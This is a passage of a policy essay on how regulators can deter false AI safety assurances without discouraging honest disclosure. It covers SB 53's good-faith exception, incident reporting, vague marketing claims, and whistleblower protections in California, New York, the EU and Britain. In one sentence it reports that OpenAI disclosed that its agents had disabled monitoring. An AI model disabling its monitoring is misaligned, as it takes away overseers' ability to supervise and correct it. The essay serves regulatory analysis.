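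Companies argue that they will publish less if regulators and courts can use their statements against them. There is some evidence for this. In 1995 Congress protected US listed companies from some lawsuits over forecasts, and Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson found in 2001 that high-technology companies then published more of them. The California case gives AI developers a similar reason for caution, because Bonta cites OpenAI's reports that its agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. Brinsa writes that the FTC also plans to request information from METR. If outside assessors' files become evidence, developers may let in fewer assessors.

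If penalties lead firms to say less, the harm depends on which statements they stop making. A regulator loses very little without a bare assurance, since Company A's letter barely changed the official's belief. Losing a concession like Meta's about released weights would be much worse. Penalties should therefore apply to false reassurances but not to honest admissions, and SB 53 sensibly attempts this with its exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A duty to report incidents also helps, because a company that must report cannot protect itself by staying quiet.

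Companies may also make their claims vaguer, replacing "99%" with "industry-leading". Courts usually treat such phrases as sales talk, so penalties for false statements won't deter companies from using them. The regulator can disregard these phrases and apply its default rule.

The worry that penalties will discourage disclosure is therefore a good reason not to punish companies for publishing safety research, but it is a poor reason to tolerate false statements to a regulator. Lawsuits like California's make the two hard to separate, because the plaintiff can use a company's admissions to prove that its promises were false. Regulators can discourage disclosure less by lowering penalties for companies that disclose early, which is roughly how the EPA obtained 11,000 chemical studies in the 1990s.

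### Employees who know better

An employee may know that an assurance is false long before an assessor or a court does. In a 2010 study of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

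SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against staff who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents and who report a substantial danger or a breach of the Act. These staff can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The engineer who ran Company A's evaluation on 3 March would probably be covered, but the policy officer who wrote the letter probably wouldn't be and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

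New York's act has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on the state's labour law. In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. In Britain, workers gain protection most easily when they report to a body on an official list, so any new AI regulator should be on it.

These laws are more useful if the regulator publishes its decision record, because employees can then compare their employer's claims with what they have seen. The regulator could add a contact address beside each entry at almost no cost. But employees can be mistaken or hold a grudge, and few know what happens across the whole company. An official who hears that Company A hid a bad result should ask for a date and a document, such as the log of the 3 March run, and then use formal powers to get the remaining evidence from the company.
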